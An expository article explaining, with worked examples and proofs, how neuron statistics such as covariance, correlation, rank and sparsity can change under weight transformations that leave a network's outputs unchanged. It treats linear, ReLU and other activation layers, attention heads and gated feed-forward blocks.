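# Why neuron statistics such as covariance, correlation and rank can change while a network's outputs stay the same

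## Hidden layers and the statistics computed from them

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers inside it. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and outputs another list, such as a score for each object the image might show. The hidden layers between the input and the output consist of simple units called neurons. Each neuron produces one number for each input list.

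Researchers who want to understand or improve a network often compute statistics from its hidden neurons, such as how strongly two neurons vary together, how many independent directions a layer's activity spans, and how much that activity reveals about the input. They interpret the results as signs of good or bad learning. But one can often change a network's weights in a way that alters these statistics, sometimes drastically, while keeping the output for every input exactly the same. Whether a statistic can change in this way depends on how it is defined and on the kind of network.

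### From weights to a table of activity

A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a fixed number for each neuron (the bias), and passes each result through an activation function. With $x$ for the incoming numbers, $W$ for the weights, $b$ for the biases and $\varphi$ for the activation function, the layer computes

$$h = \varphi(Wx + b).$$

The list $h$, with one number per neuron, is the layer's activation vector for that input. In a linear layer, $\varphi$ changes nothing, so $h = Wx + b$. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer, $\varphi(a) = \max(a, 0)$, so a neuron outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps that reduce the error on example inputs. Once training ends, a given input always produces the same activation vector. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also contain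 such layers. Most recent transformers use a gated version, which applies two weight tables to the same input, passes one result through the activation function, and multiplies it by the other result, neuron by neuron. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula.

Statistics need many inputs. Running $N$ inputs through a layer of $D$ neurons and stacking the activation vectors gives a matrix $H$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, call this matrix the layer's representation. A row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and a column holds one neuron's response to all of them. A made-up ReLU layer with three neurons and four inputs is enough to show every statistic at work:

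| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input C | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Input D | 2 | 1 | 0 |

### Definitions

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *On the Statistical and Information-Theoretic Characteristics of Deep Network Representations*, put the most popular of these statistics side by side in order to test the claims that people attach to them. The simplest are the mean and the variance of neuron $j$,

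$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n h_{nj}, \qquad v_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (h_{nj}-\mu_j)^2.$$

The mean is the neuron's average activity, and the variance measures how far its activity spreads around that average. In the example, the means are 2, 1 and 0, and the variances are 2, 1.5 and 0. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, $\sigma_j$.

**Covariance** extends the idea to a pair of neurons:

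$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n (h_{ni}-\mu_i)(h_{nj}-\mu_j).$$

The covariance of two neurons is positive when they tend to exceed their means on the same inputs, and negative when one tends to be above its mean where the other is below. Neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1.5. The covariance matrix holds the covariances of all pairs, with the variances on its diagonal. Its entries depend on the scale of each neuron's activity, so doubling the activity of neuron 1 doubles its covariance with neuron 2.

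**Correlation** removes the units:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

Correlation lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely two neurons follow a straight-line relation, regardless of their scales. For neurons 1 and 2 it is 0.87. It is undefined for any pair that includes neuron 3, because the formula would divide by zero. For ReLU layers, Choi and colleagues compute covariance and correlation from the positive activity values only, and they warn that including the zeros would give different numbers.

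**Rank** describes the layer as a whole:

$$r = \operatorname{rank}(C).$$

The rank of the covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which the layer's activity varies. In the example, the rank is 2. With $N$ inputs, the rank cannot exceed $N-1$, however many neurons there are. Measured layers usually have a few directions with large variance and many with very little, but the rank counts them all equally. Researchers therefore tend to report a rank estimate that weights each direction by its variance.

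**Sparsity** is the share of zeros in the matrix,

$$P_s = \frac{\text{number of zero entries in } H}{N D},$$

or the probability that a random neuron is silent on a random input; here it is 7/12. A **dead unit** is a neuron silent on all the inputs, $h_{nj} = 0$ for every $n$, like neuron 3. Every dead unit takes one possible direction away from the rank. Sparsity puts no such limit on it. If each of 100 inputs switches on a different one of 100 neurons, 99% of the entries are zero and the rank is 99. If 100 neurons all copy one neuron that never falls silent, no entry is zero and the rank is 1.

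**Mutual information** comes from information theory. Between the input and the activation vector it is

$$I(x;h) = \sum_{x,h} p(x,h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,h)}{p(x)\,p(h)},$$

the number of bits by which knowing the activation vector reduces uncertainty about the input. The four inputs above produce four different activation vectors, so if they are equally likely the layer identifies the input completely, and $I(x;h)$ is 2 bits. Had inputs B and D produced the same vector, it would be 1.5 bits. Researchers compute a second value, $I(h;y)$, for what the layer reveals about the correct answer $y$. Real layers hardly ever give two inputs exactly the same vector, so published values come from estimates that group similar vectors together or add noise.

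### The choice of inputs

All of these statistics depend on the inputs as well as the weights. Removing input C from the example lowers the covariance of neurons 1 and 2 from 1.5 to 0.22 and their correlation from 0.87 to 0.5, without changing any weights. Choi and colleagues compute their statistics over a test set, which has 10,000 images for handwritten digits, as a stand-in for the unknown true distribution of inputs.

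In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through OPT, a family of language models with ReLU layers. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never activated. This count doesn't distinguish neurons that cannot activate from those that respond only to patterns too rare to appear in the data. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports an experiment that masked the roughly 30% of hidden units that had gone silent early in training, then completed the remaining 90% of the run without them. Masking an equal share of units at random made performance collapse. Unlike a count of inactive neurons, this experiment showed that the silent units were dispensable for that training run.

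The same weights can also behave very differently on different kinds of data. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear readout to the hidden layers of a small language model so that it turned text into curves, then found the closest match for each curve among 10,000 real time series. The curves from 1,920 text passages matched 686 different series. Curves from random tokens passed through the same weights matched 4, and those from text passed through random weights matched 54. While later retraining the model for forecasting, the researchers tracked a rank estimate on time series and, for some versions, separately on text.

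### Conclusions people draw from the statistics

The oldest common interpretation is that networks generalise better, meaning they do better on inputs not seen in training, when their neurons vary independently. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced dropout, which switches off each hidden neuron with probability one half on every training case so that no neuron can rely on particular others. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, introduced DeCov, which directly penalises covariances between neurons during training. They had noticed that covariance and the gap between training and validation accuracy both shrink as training data grow, and they asked whether one causes the other. The two methods may affect a layer differently,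 since Choi and colleagues later found that dropout raised the correlation between active neurons.

A related recent idea concerns networks that learn from images without labels and pass their activation vectors to other users. *LeJEPA* (2025) argues that these vectors should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which is bell-shaped with equal spread in every direction and no correlations, because this minimises the worst-case error over tasks not yet known. A reply, *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026), objects that the argument covers only the worst case, while natural tasks have structure that can make an uneven distribution work better. Both papers address how easily someone else can fit a new readout to the layer, not whether the original network gives better answers.

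People often interpret low or falling rank as compression. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked a rank estimate while two families of language models trained. The estimate collapsed early, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again in what they call a "compression-seeking" phase, during which accuracy on questions that need long context improved. One of their checks complicates that interpretation. Removing the ten directions of largest variance from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model lowered its accuracy on science questions only from 0.970 to 0.966, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 0.155. The task evidently depended heavily on directions that contribute little to a rank estimate.

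The third reading is that falling mutual information reflects the forgetting of detail. It comes from the information bottleneck account, in which a good layer keeps what predicts the answer and discards the rest of the input. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported that small networks first fit the labels and then spend most of their training discarding detail, though others have disputed how general this finding is. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of large language models in the same terms, and reports that estimated information about the input first rises and then slowly falls.

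### Same outputs, different hidden layers

All three readings use a number measured inside the network to judge what the network does. It therefore matters whether two networks that give the same output for every input must also have the same values for these numbers. Two such networks make the same mistakes on every possible test. If their neurons are correlated in one and uncorrelated in the other, correlation alone cannot be what makes a network generalise, although it may still occur alongside something in training that does.

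Networks with the same outputs can have hidden layers that look different. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. Both draw the same picture of a skull, but one came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from ordinary training. Because the inputs are positions, each hidden neuron's activity also forms a picture, and the two networks' sets of pictures have little in common. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) used a network with one linear hidden layer that places items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that made the items' activation vectors trace the outline of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy on the training items.

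Saying which statistics survive requires the notion of invariance. A measure $m$ is invariant under a class of changes if $m(T(H)) = m(H)$ for every representation $H$ and every change $T$ in the class. Klabunde and colleagues list six classes in common use: reordering the neurons, rotation (with reflections), multiplying all activity by one positive number, adding a fixed vector, any invertible linear map, and any invertible affine map, which combines a linear map with an added vector. The list has gaps. Per-neuron scaling, which multiplies each neuron by its own positive number, is an invertible linear map but in general not a rotation. The small example shows how much the class matters:

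| Measure | Original | Neuron 1 doubled | Neurons 1 and 2 rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance of neurons 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Correlation of neurons 1 and 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| Sparsity | 7/12 | 7/12 | 6/12 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mutual information with the input | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Rescaling each neuron separately leaves correlation unchanged, but rotating the activations can change it, so whether correlation is invariant depends on the class of transformations considered. If the network's output must stay the same, the activation function limits which transformations are allowed. After the rotation, for example, the second neuron's activity on input B is about −1.4, which a linear neuron can produce but a ReLU neuron cannot, because its output is never negative.

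## Changing a linear layer and undoing the change in the next layer

One can apply any invertible affine map, not just a rotation, to a linear layer's output without changing the network's output, provided that the next layer's weights change to match. Choi and colleagues prove this in the first theorem of their paper and call the resulting networks Identical Output Networks. The idea behind the proof is much older. Baldi and Hornik (1989) pointed out in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two weight matrices of a linear network doesn't change their product, so only the overall map from input to output can be unique.

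### The construction and its proof

Let the linear layer compute $h = W_1x + b_1$, where $x$ is the activity of the layer before it, and let the next layer begin by forming $u = W_2h + b_2$. It makes no difference what happens to $u$ afterwards. The next layer may apply a ReLU to it, or $u$ may be the network's output. Now choose any invertible matrix $Q$, with one row and one column per neuron, and any vector $m$. The new network has the weights and biases

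$$\tilde W_1 = QW_1, \qquad \tilde b_1 = Q(b_1 - m), \qquad \tilde W_2 = W_2Q^{-1}, \qquad \tilde b_2 = b_2 + W_2m,$$

and keeps the old values everywhere else.

To prove that the outputs agree, follow one input through both networks. The layers below the change have their old weights, so $x$ is the same in both. The new linear layer then produces

$$\tilde h = QW_1x + Q(b_1 - m) = Q(W_1x + b_1 - m) = Q(h - m).$$

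The first step puts in the new weights, the second takes out the common factor $Q$, and the third uses the definition of $h$. Taking out $Q$ is the step that needs a linear layer, since a ReLU would stand in the way for most choices of $Q$. The next layer forms

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde u &= W_2Q^{-1}\,Q(h - m) + b_2 + W_2m \\ &= W_2h - W_2m + b_2 + W_2m \\ &= W_2h + b_2 = u.\end{aligned}$$

In the second line, $Q^{-1}$ has cancelled $Q$. In the third, the term that the shift subtracted cancels the term that the new bias adds. The later layers receive the same $u$ and have the same weights, so the output is the same. No step depends on the particular input, so the two networks agree on all inputs.

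The proof assumes that only the next layer takes $h$ as input. Any other part of the network that uses $h$ needs the same correction. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give the same construction without $m$ in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of weight changes that leave the output unchanged. They note that it also applies within a large network, to any pair of adjacent layers that has this form. For a layer of 100 neurons, $Q$ and $m$ together contain 10,100 numbers, and almost any values will work.

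The effect on the covariance matrix is simple to write down:

$$\tilde C = QCQ^{\top},$$

where $Q^{\top}$ is $Q$ with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector $m$ drops out, because covariance measures deviations from the mean. If $C$ has full rank, one can take $m$ to be the layer's mean and $Q$ to be a whitening matrix, and every pair of neurons then has correlation zero. Choi and colleagues add that one can reach any other covariance matrix too, as long as its rank equals the rank of $C$.

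### Two neurons and one output

A network with two inputs, two linear hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the change. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and all the biases are zero. The hidden neurons compute $a$ and $a+b$. The readout (the weights from the hidden layer to the output) is $(1, 1)$, so the output is $a + (a+b) = 2a+b$.

The variance of $a+b$ is 2, and its covariance with $a$ is 1, because the two neurons share $a$ and nothing else. The covariance matrix and correlation are

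$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1\cdot 2}} \approx 0.71.$$

Now apply

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This $Q$ leaves the first neuron unchanged and subtracts it from the second, so the neurons become $a$ and $b$. The new readout is $(1,1)\,Q^{-1} = (2,1)$, and the output is still $2a+b$. For example, if $a=3$ and $b=-1$, the old neurons are 3 and 2, which sum to 5. The new neurons are 3 and −1, and $2\cdot3 - 1$ is also 5. But the covariance matrix is now the identity, so the correlation is 0.

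Changing the layer can also increase the correlation. If the second neuron computes $a + 0.1b$, the two neurons are almost copies of each other, and the readout needs large weights of opposite sign to recover the small difference between them.

| Hidden neurons | Variances | Covariance | Correlation | Readout | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $a+b$ | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.71 | $(1, 1)$ | $2a+b$ |
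| $a$ and $b$ | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | $(2, 1)$ | $2a+b$ |
| $a$ and $a+0.1b$ | 1 and 1.01 | 1 | 0.995 | $(-8, 10)$ | $2a+b$ |

The same method can create dead neurons. Suppose the layer had a third, redundant neuron, so that the three computed $a$, $a+b$ and $b$. An invertible $Q$ can keep $a$ and $b$ and replace the remaining neuron with $(a+b) - a - b$, which is zero on every input. Choi and colleagues observe that a linear layer can have as many dead neurons as its total number of neurons minus its rank, without any loss of performance. They use this to question the common advice to reduce the number of dead neurons.

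### Why the map has to be invertible

The new readout contains $Q^{-1}$, so the recipe works only if $Q$ is invertible. A matrix with no inverse loses information. If $Q$ turns both neurons of the example into $a$, inputs that differ only in $b$ produce the same activation vector, and no later weights can restore the different outputs that the original network gave them.

A map without an inverse can still preserve the output if it discards only information the next layer doesn't use. If the next layer adds the neurons $a$ and $a+b$, replacing them with $2a+b$ and 0 loses information about the input, but the new readout $(1, 0)$ still gives the right output. This replacement works when the next layer computes that sum, whereas an invertible $Q$ works for any readout. The replacement also lowers the rank from 2 to 1, which no invertible map can do.

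Such exceptions cannot occur when the readout has enough outputs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves a converse for the last hidden layer. If two networks give equal output scores on the same inputs, then, under conditions that rule out degenerate cases, an invertible linear map must connect their final hidden layers. If the readout has biases, the map may also include a shift. The network with one output and two neurons does not meet those conditions, because one output value cannot determine two neuron values. Where the conditions hold, the function determines the final layer up to an invertible affine map, and the choice of map is the freedom that Choi and colleagues' theorem describes.

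### Where linear layers occur

Most hidden layers in working networks have an activation function, but linear ones also occur in practice. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a large model with less compute, leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. The few numbers that pass from $A$ to $B$ form a linear hidden layer. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), which compares the weight changes of fine-tuned language models, notes that replacing $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^{-1}A$, for any invertible $R$, gives the same fine-tuned model. The paper therefore computes its similarity measures from the product alone, so that they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of factors.

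Attention blocks in transformers, which move information between positions in a text, are another case. Each block multiplies the vector at one position by a query matrix and the vector at another by a key matrix, and the inner product of the two results determines how much the first position draws on the second. No activation function comes between the two matrices, so in the original design of attention one can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and undo this in the keys, as Zhao and colleagues show. This changes the individual query and key numbers without changing the attention scores.

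The most common case is the input to a linear readout, such as the last step of an image classifier. If the final hidden layer is linear, $Q$ can be multiplied into its weights. If it ends in a ReLU, changing its weights generally cannot produce $Q(h-m)$, so an extra linear layer is needed between the ReLU and the readout. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this on trained networks by multiplying the final hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the readout by its inverse. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, and the largest change in any output score was about 0.000015, which is rounding error. A convolutional network trained on small photographs gave the same result.

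Choi and colleagues also inserted a linear layer, but before training. It was the sixth layer of a seven-layer digit classifier, and the only linear one. The average correlation was 0.25 in both the fifth and the sixth layer without dropout, and 0.70 in the fifth and 0.53 in the sixth with dropout. They considered the two layers similar enough to conjecture that correlation matters as little in the fifth layer, which uses ReLU, as in the linear sixth. The conjecture may be right, but the similarity is weak support for it, because two layers can have equal correlations even though only one permits an arbitrary $Q$.

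### What a function determines and what training finds

A function determines a statistic if the statistic has the same value in every network that computes the function. In the two-neuron example, networks that compute the same function have correlations of 0, 0.71 and 0.995, so the function determines neither covariance nor correlation. Low correlation alone therefore cannot explain good generalisation.

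In their abstract, Choi and colleagues go further and write that the construction proves correlation "irrelevant to the performance". In the body of the paper, they say more cautiously that they see no reason to pursue low correlation unless penalising it somehow helps the optimiser reach a better network. This exception is a large one because the theorem compares finished networks, whereas people penalise correlation during training, when the function is still changing. A penalty could lead training to a different function, and the theorem does not show whether that function would be better. The theorem also does not show that a statistic is useless as a diagnostic. If a training method tends to produce both high correlation and poor generalisation, then high correlation can be a useful warning sign among networks trained by that method.

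Gradient descent, the usual method of training, does depend on the choice of $Q$. Suppose the networks with neurons $(a, a+b)$ and $(a, b)$, which both output $2a + b$, each take one more training step of small size $\eta$ on data where only the coefficient on $a$ needs to shrink. After the step updates both weight matrices, the first network outputs approximately $(2-4\eta)a + (1-\eta)b$ and the second approximately $(2-6\eta)a + b$, so they no longer compute the same function. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) identifies this as a practical defect of LoRA training, where two pairs of factors with the same product can receive different updates, and proposes an optimiser designed to remove the difference.

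*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) raises the same objection to treating all invertible maps as equivalent. Even in the linear case, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. The hidden layer with neurons $a$ and $a+b$ has variances of 2.62 and 0.38 along its two main directions. If we froze this layer and trained a new readout on it, the error along the first direction would initially shrink about seven times as fast as the error along the second. On the layer with neurons $a$ and $b$, the error would shrink at the same rate along both directions. The two readouts would fit equally well given enough time, but they would differ if training stopped early. Rotations are an exception, because they don't change the course of gradient descent on a linear model.

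Baldi and Hornik expected the matrix $C$ that separates a trained linear network from the simplest solution to look rather "random", and thought this explained why the work in early simulations seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden neurons. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025), a survey of training in the limit of very small steps, explains that the starting weights determine which of the equivalent networks training reaches. In a network with one hidden layer, training in this limit keeps the matrix $W_1W_1^{\top} - W_2^{\top}W_2$ constant. If all the weights start near zero, this matrix stays near zero, so the two layers have nearly the same singular values.

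In the example, neither the correlated nor the uncorrelated network meets that condition. The readout has a single row, so $W_2^{\top}W_2$ has rank 1, and to meet the condition $W_1$ must be close to rank 1. Both hidden neurons are then nearly multiples of $2a+b$. Braun and colleagues reach the same arrangement without assuming any learning algorithm, by deriving the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 5 for the network with neurons $a$ and $a+b$, 7 for the one with $a$ and $b$, and about 4.47 when both neurons are multiples of $2a+b$ and the layers are in balance. A penalty on squared weights, which is common in training, would therefore favour the last network. Its neurons have a correlation of 1 or −1, unless one always outputs zero, although networks that compute the same function can have any correlation between their neurons.

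## Which changes each kind of network permits

A linear layer permits any invertible affine map of its activity because the next weights act on that activity directly and can undo the map. Most hidden activity first passes through another operation, such as the activation function in a ReLU layer, or a normalisation or position-encoding step in a transformer. The weights after that operation can undo only some maps, so the permitted changes depend on which operation follows the altered weights.

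For a layer with an activation function, write $z = W_1x + b_1$ for the weighted sums, or pre-activations, so that $h = \varphi(z)$ and the next layer forms $W_2h + b_2$. Multiplying $W_1$ and $b_1$ by an invertible matrix $A$ turns $z$ into $Az$. The next layer can undo this if some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\varphi(Az) = B\,\varphi(z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

because replacing $W_2$ with $W_2B^{-1}$ then restores the old result.

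### Scaling and reordering in ReLU layers

For any positive number $a$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(ax) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

ReLU networks permit rescaling because $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive $a$. If $x$ is positive, both sides equal $ax$, and otherwise both are zero. You can therefore double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. Each neuron can have its own factor, but the factor must be positive. With $a=-1$ and $x=3$, for example, the left side is 0 and the right side is −3. Reordering the neurons in a layer also preserves the output if each neuron keeps its weights and bias, since the layer applies the same function to every neuron.

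A rotation fails even with two neurons. Suppose their pre-activations are $(-2,-1)$ on one input and $(-1,-1)$ on another. After the ReLU both inputs give $(0,0)$, so the next layer cannot tell them apart. Now rotate the pre-activations by 45°, which turns $(z_1,z_2)$ into $\left(\tfrac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}\right)$:

| Pre-activations | After ReLU | Rotated pre-activations | After ReLU |
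|---|---|---|---|
| $(-2,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(-2.12,\ 0.71)$ | $(0,\ 0.71)$ |
| $(-1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ | $(-1.41,\ 0)$ | $(0,0)$ |

The rotated layer separates two inputs that the original layer merged. No matrix $B$ can produce this, because $B$ sends $(0,0)$ to $(0,0)$.

Only scaling and reordering are possible. Suppose $\mathrm{ReLU}(Az) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every $z$. If neuron $j$'s pre-activation is −1 and all others are zero, the right side is zero, so column $j$ of $A$ has no negative entries. If it is +1 instead, the left side is column $j$ of $A$ and the right side is column $j$ of $B$, so $B = A$. Now suppose some row of $A$ had two positive entries, $p$ for neuron $j$ and $q$ for neuron $k$. Let their pre-activations be 1 and $-t$, with $t > p/q$ and all others zero. In that row, the left side is $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - tq) = 0$ but the right side is $p$, a contradiction. Each row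 therefore has at most one positive entry, and because $A$ is invertible, each row and each column has exactly one.

According to the second theorem of Choi and colleagues, one can replace a ReLU layer's activity $h$ with $Qh$ without changing the network's output if $Q$ has one positive entry in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. They add that no other $Q$ works. Unlike their theorem for linear layers, this one allows no shift $m$, because a ReLU neuron's activity cannot fall below zero. When they multiplied the neurons in the fifth layer of a digit classifier by random factors between 0 and 1, the average covariance fell from 4.29 to 1.04, while the average correlation stayed at 0.28 and the error rate at 2.54%.

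Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, compared permitted and forbidden changes. They took a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy, transformed one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Random scaling and reordering reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. This is consistent with the algebra. However, retraining can find a different function with similar accuracy, so the test is less strict than comparing outputs.

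### When a ReLU layer permits more

The claim that no other $Q$ works needs two assumptions that the theorem doesn't state.

One is that the pre-activations range freely. The argument above needed an input that makes one neuron positive and another strongly negative, and a network may have no such input. Suppose the earlier two-neuron network, with neurons $a$ and $a+b$ and readout $(1,1)$, has a ReLU on each neuron, and $a$ and $b$ are outputs of an earlier ReLU layer. Since $a$ and $b$ are never negative, the new ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. Changing the neurons to $a$ and $b$ and the readout to $(2,1)$ therefore keeps the output the same for every input. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated with equal variance, the correlation of the two neurons falls from 0.71 to 0. The two networks would output 2 and 3 if $a=-1$ and $b=3$, but $a$ is never negative, so this is a counterexample to the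 theorem as written.

In the seven-layer digit classifier that Choi and colleagues trained without a regulariser, the first ReLU layer behaved almost like a linear one on the test images. Its sparsity on those images was 0.00 to two decimal places, meaning that its neurons almost never output zero. A mixing map, combined with a shift large enough to keep the neurons positive, would have changed their correlations with little effect on the test outputs.

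The proof also assumes that every direction of activity affects the next layer. Choi and colleagues cancel $W_2$ from both sides of an equation, which is valid only if $W_2$ sends no nonzero vector to zero. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, for example, it can be turned into a copy of any other neuron, giving the two a correlation of 1, without changing the output. A layer of 100 neurons that feeds ten class scores always has at least 90 directions that don't affect the scores. The proof doesn't exclude extra changes in such a layer, but the layer may still not permit rotations, since the ReLU restricts what it can produce.

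Deep ReLU networks can permit function-preserving changes beyond scaling and reordering, which mathematicians call hidden symmetries. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) describe several ways these arise. The survey's simplest example is a neuron with one input, whose incoming weight is zero. It outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, and no positive factor turns one bias into the other. For networks whose layers are all wider than the input, Grigsby and colleagues prove that a set of weights with positive volume has no hidden symmetries, though this set may still be a small share of all weights. In their experiments, the probability of having none rose with the width of the input and the layers, and fell with depth. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, Petzka and colleagues (2020) found no symmetries beyond scaling and reordering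 unless two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary.

### Other activation functions

Godfrey and colleagues define the intertwiner group of an activation function as the set of matrices $A$ for which a matching $B$ exists. The equality must hold at every $z$, and the definition does not involve the weights on either side, so the group covers the changes that work in every network with that activation function. One can apply a different member of the group in every layer at once. Godfrey and colleagues compute the group for several functions; the row for tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, comes from Zhao and colleagues.

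| Activation function | Permitted $A$ | Matching $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (linear layer) | Any invertible matrix | $A$ |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$ | Reordering | $A$ |
| ReLU | Reordering and positive scaling | $A$ |
| Leaky ReLU, with a slope other than 1 for negative values | Reordering and positive scaling | $A$ |
| Polynomial $x^d$, with $d$ at least 2 | Reordering and nonzero scaling | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $d$ |
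| Tanh | Reordering and sign flips | $A$ |

Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged because $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$. Sussmann (1992) proved that, under certain conditions, reordering neurons and flipping signs in this way are the only changes to a tanh network's weights that preserve the function it computes.

The sigmoid permits a similar change, which the definition excludes because it covers only linear maps. Since the sigmoid of $-x$ is one minus the sigmoid of $x$, negating a neuron's incoming weights and bias turns its activity $h$ into $1-h$. Negating the next layer's weight $w$ for that neuron and adding the old $w$ to the next layer's bias restores the output. The neuron's correlations with all others change sign, as they do after a sign flip in a tanh layer.

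For every function in the table except the identity, the permitted changes can't mix neurons, so they preserve the sizes of the correlations within a layer, though not always their signs. This restriction is strict only when the outputs must stay exactly the same. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.99 permits the same exact changes as an ordinary ReLU, but it's so nearly linear that a rotation would barely change the output.

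The same algebra applies to some fine-tuning methods. A scaling adapter multiplies activity by learned factors, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the activation function determines when those factors can be folded into the preceding weights.

### Attention heads

An attention block in a transformer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets. Each head averages the value vectors of all positions using these weights, then multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$.

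As with the attention example among the linear layers, one can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix $A$ and undo this in the keys. The inverse transpose $A^{-\top}$ does so, because for a query $q$ and a key $k$

$$(Aq)^{\top}(A^{-\top}k) = q^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}k = q^{\top}k.$$

The value vectors have the same freedom for a different reason. Averaging over positions treats every component of a vector alike, so a matrix can pass through it. With $p_n$ for the weight on position $n$ and $v_n$ for its value vector,

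$$W_OA^{-1}\sum_n p_n\,Av_n = W_O\sum_n p_n v_n.$$

Zhao and colleagues note that each attention head can have its own two matrices, one for queries and keys and another for values, and that one can also reorder the heads. In a head with 128 components, each matrix has 16,384 freely adjustable entries. Correlations between a value vector's components are as arbitrary as those in any linear layer.

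Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which restricts the changes that can be made to the query and key weights without affecting the outputs. It groups the components of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The inner product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens. A change to the query weights acts before this rotation, so a matching change to the key weights can cancel it only if the change commutes with the rotations at every position. Rotations within one pair's plane meet this condition, but matrices that mix pairs rotating at different speeds do not.

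Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, conclude that rotary encoding leaves one free rotation angle per pair of query and key components. A head with 128 components therefore has 64 free angles, whereas an unrestricted rotation has 8,128. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that one can also still multiply a head's queries by a number and divide its keys by the same number. The same reasoning permits a different number for each pair. Rotary encoding does not act on the values, so it does not restrict how they can be changed.

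Some models save memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. The shared keys or values can still change without changing the outputs, provided every head in the group has a matching correction.

### Gated feed-forward blocks

The feed-forward block in Llama-style models, called SwiGLU, computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\,h,$$

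where $\odot$ multiplies neuron by neuron and $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a/(1+e^{-a})$. The activity $h$ is proportional to the "up" factor, so one can multiply a neuron's up weights by $c$ and divide its down weights by $c$, as Kim observes. No activation function acts on that factor, so $c$ can even be negative, which flips the sign of the neuron's correlations.

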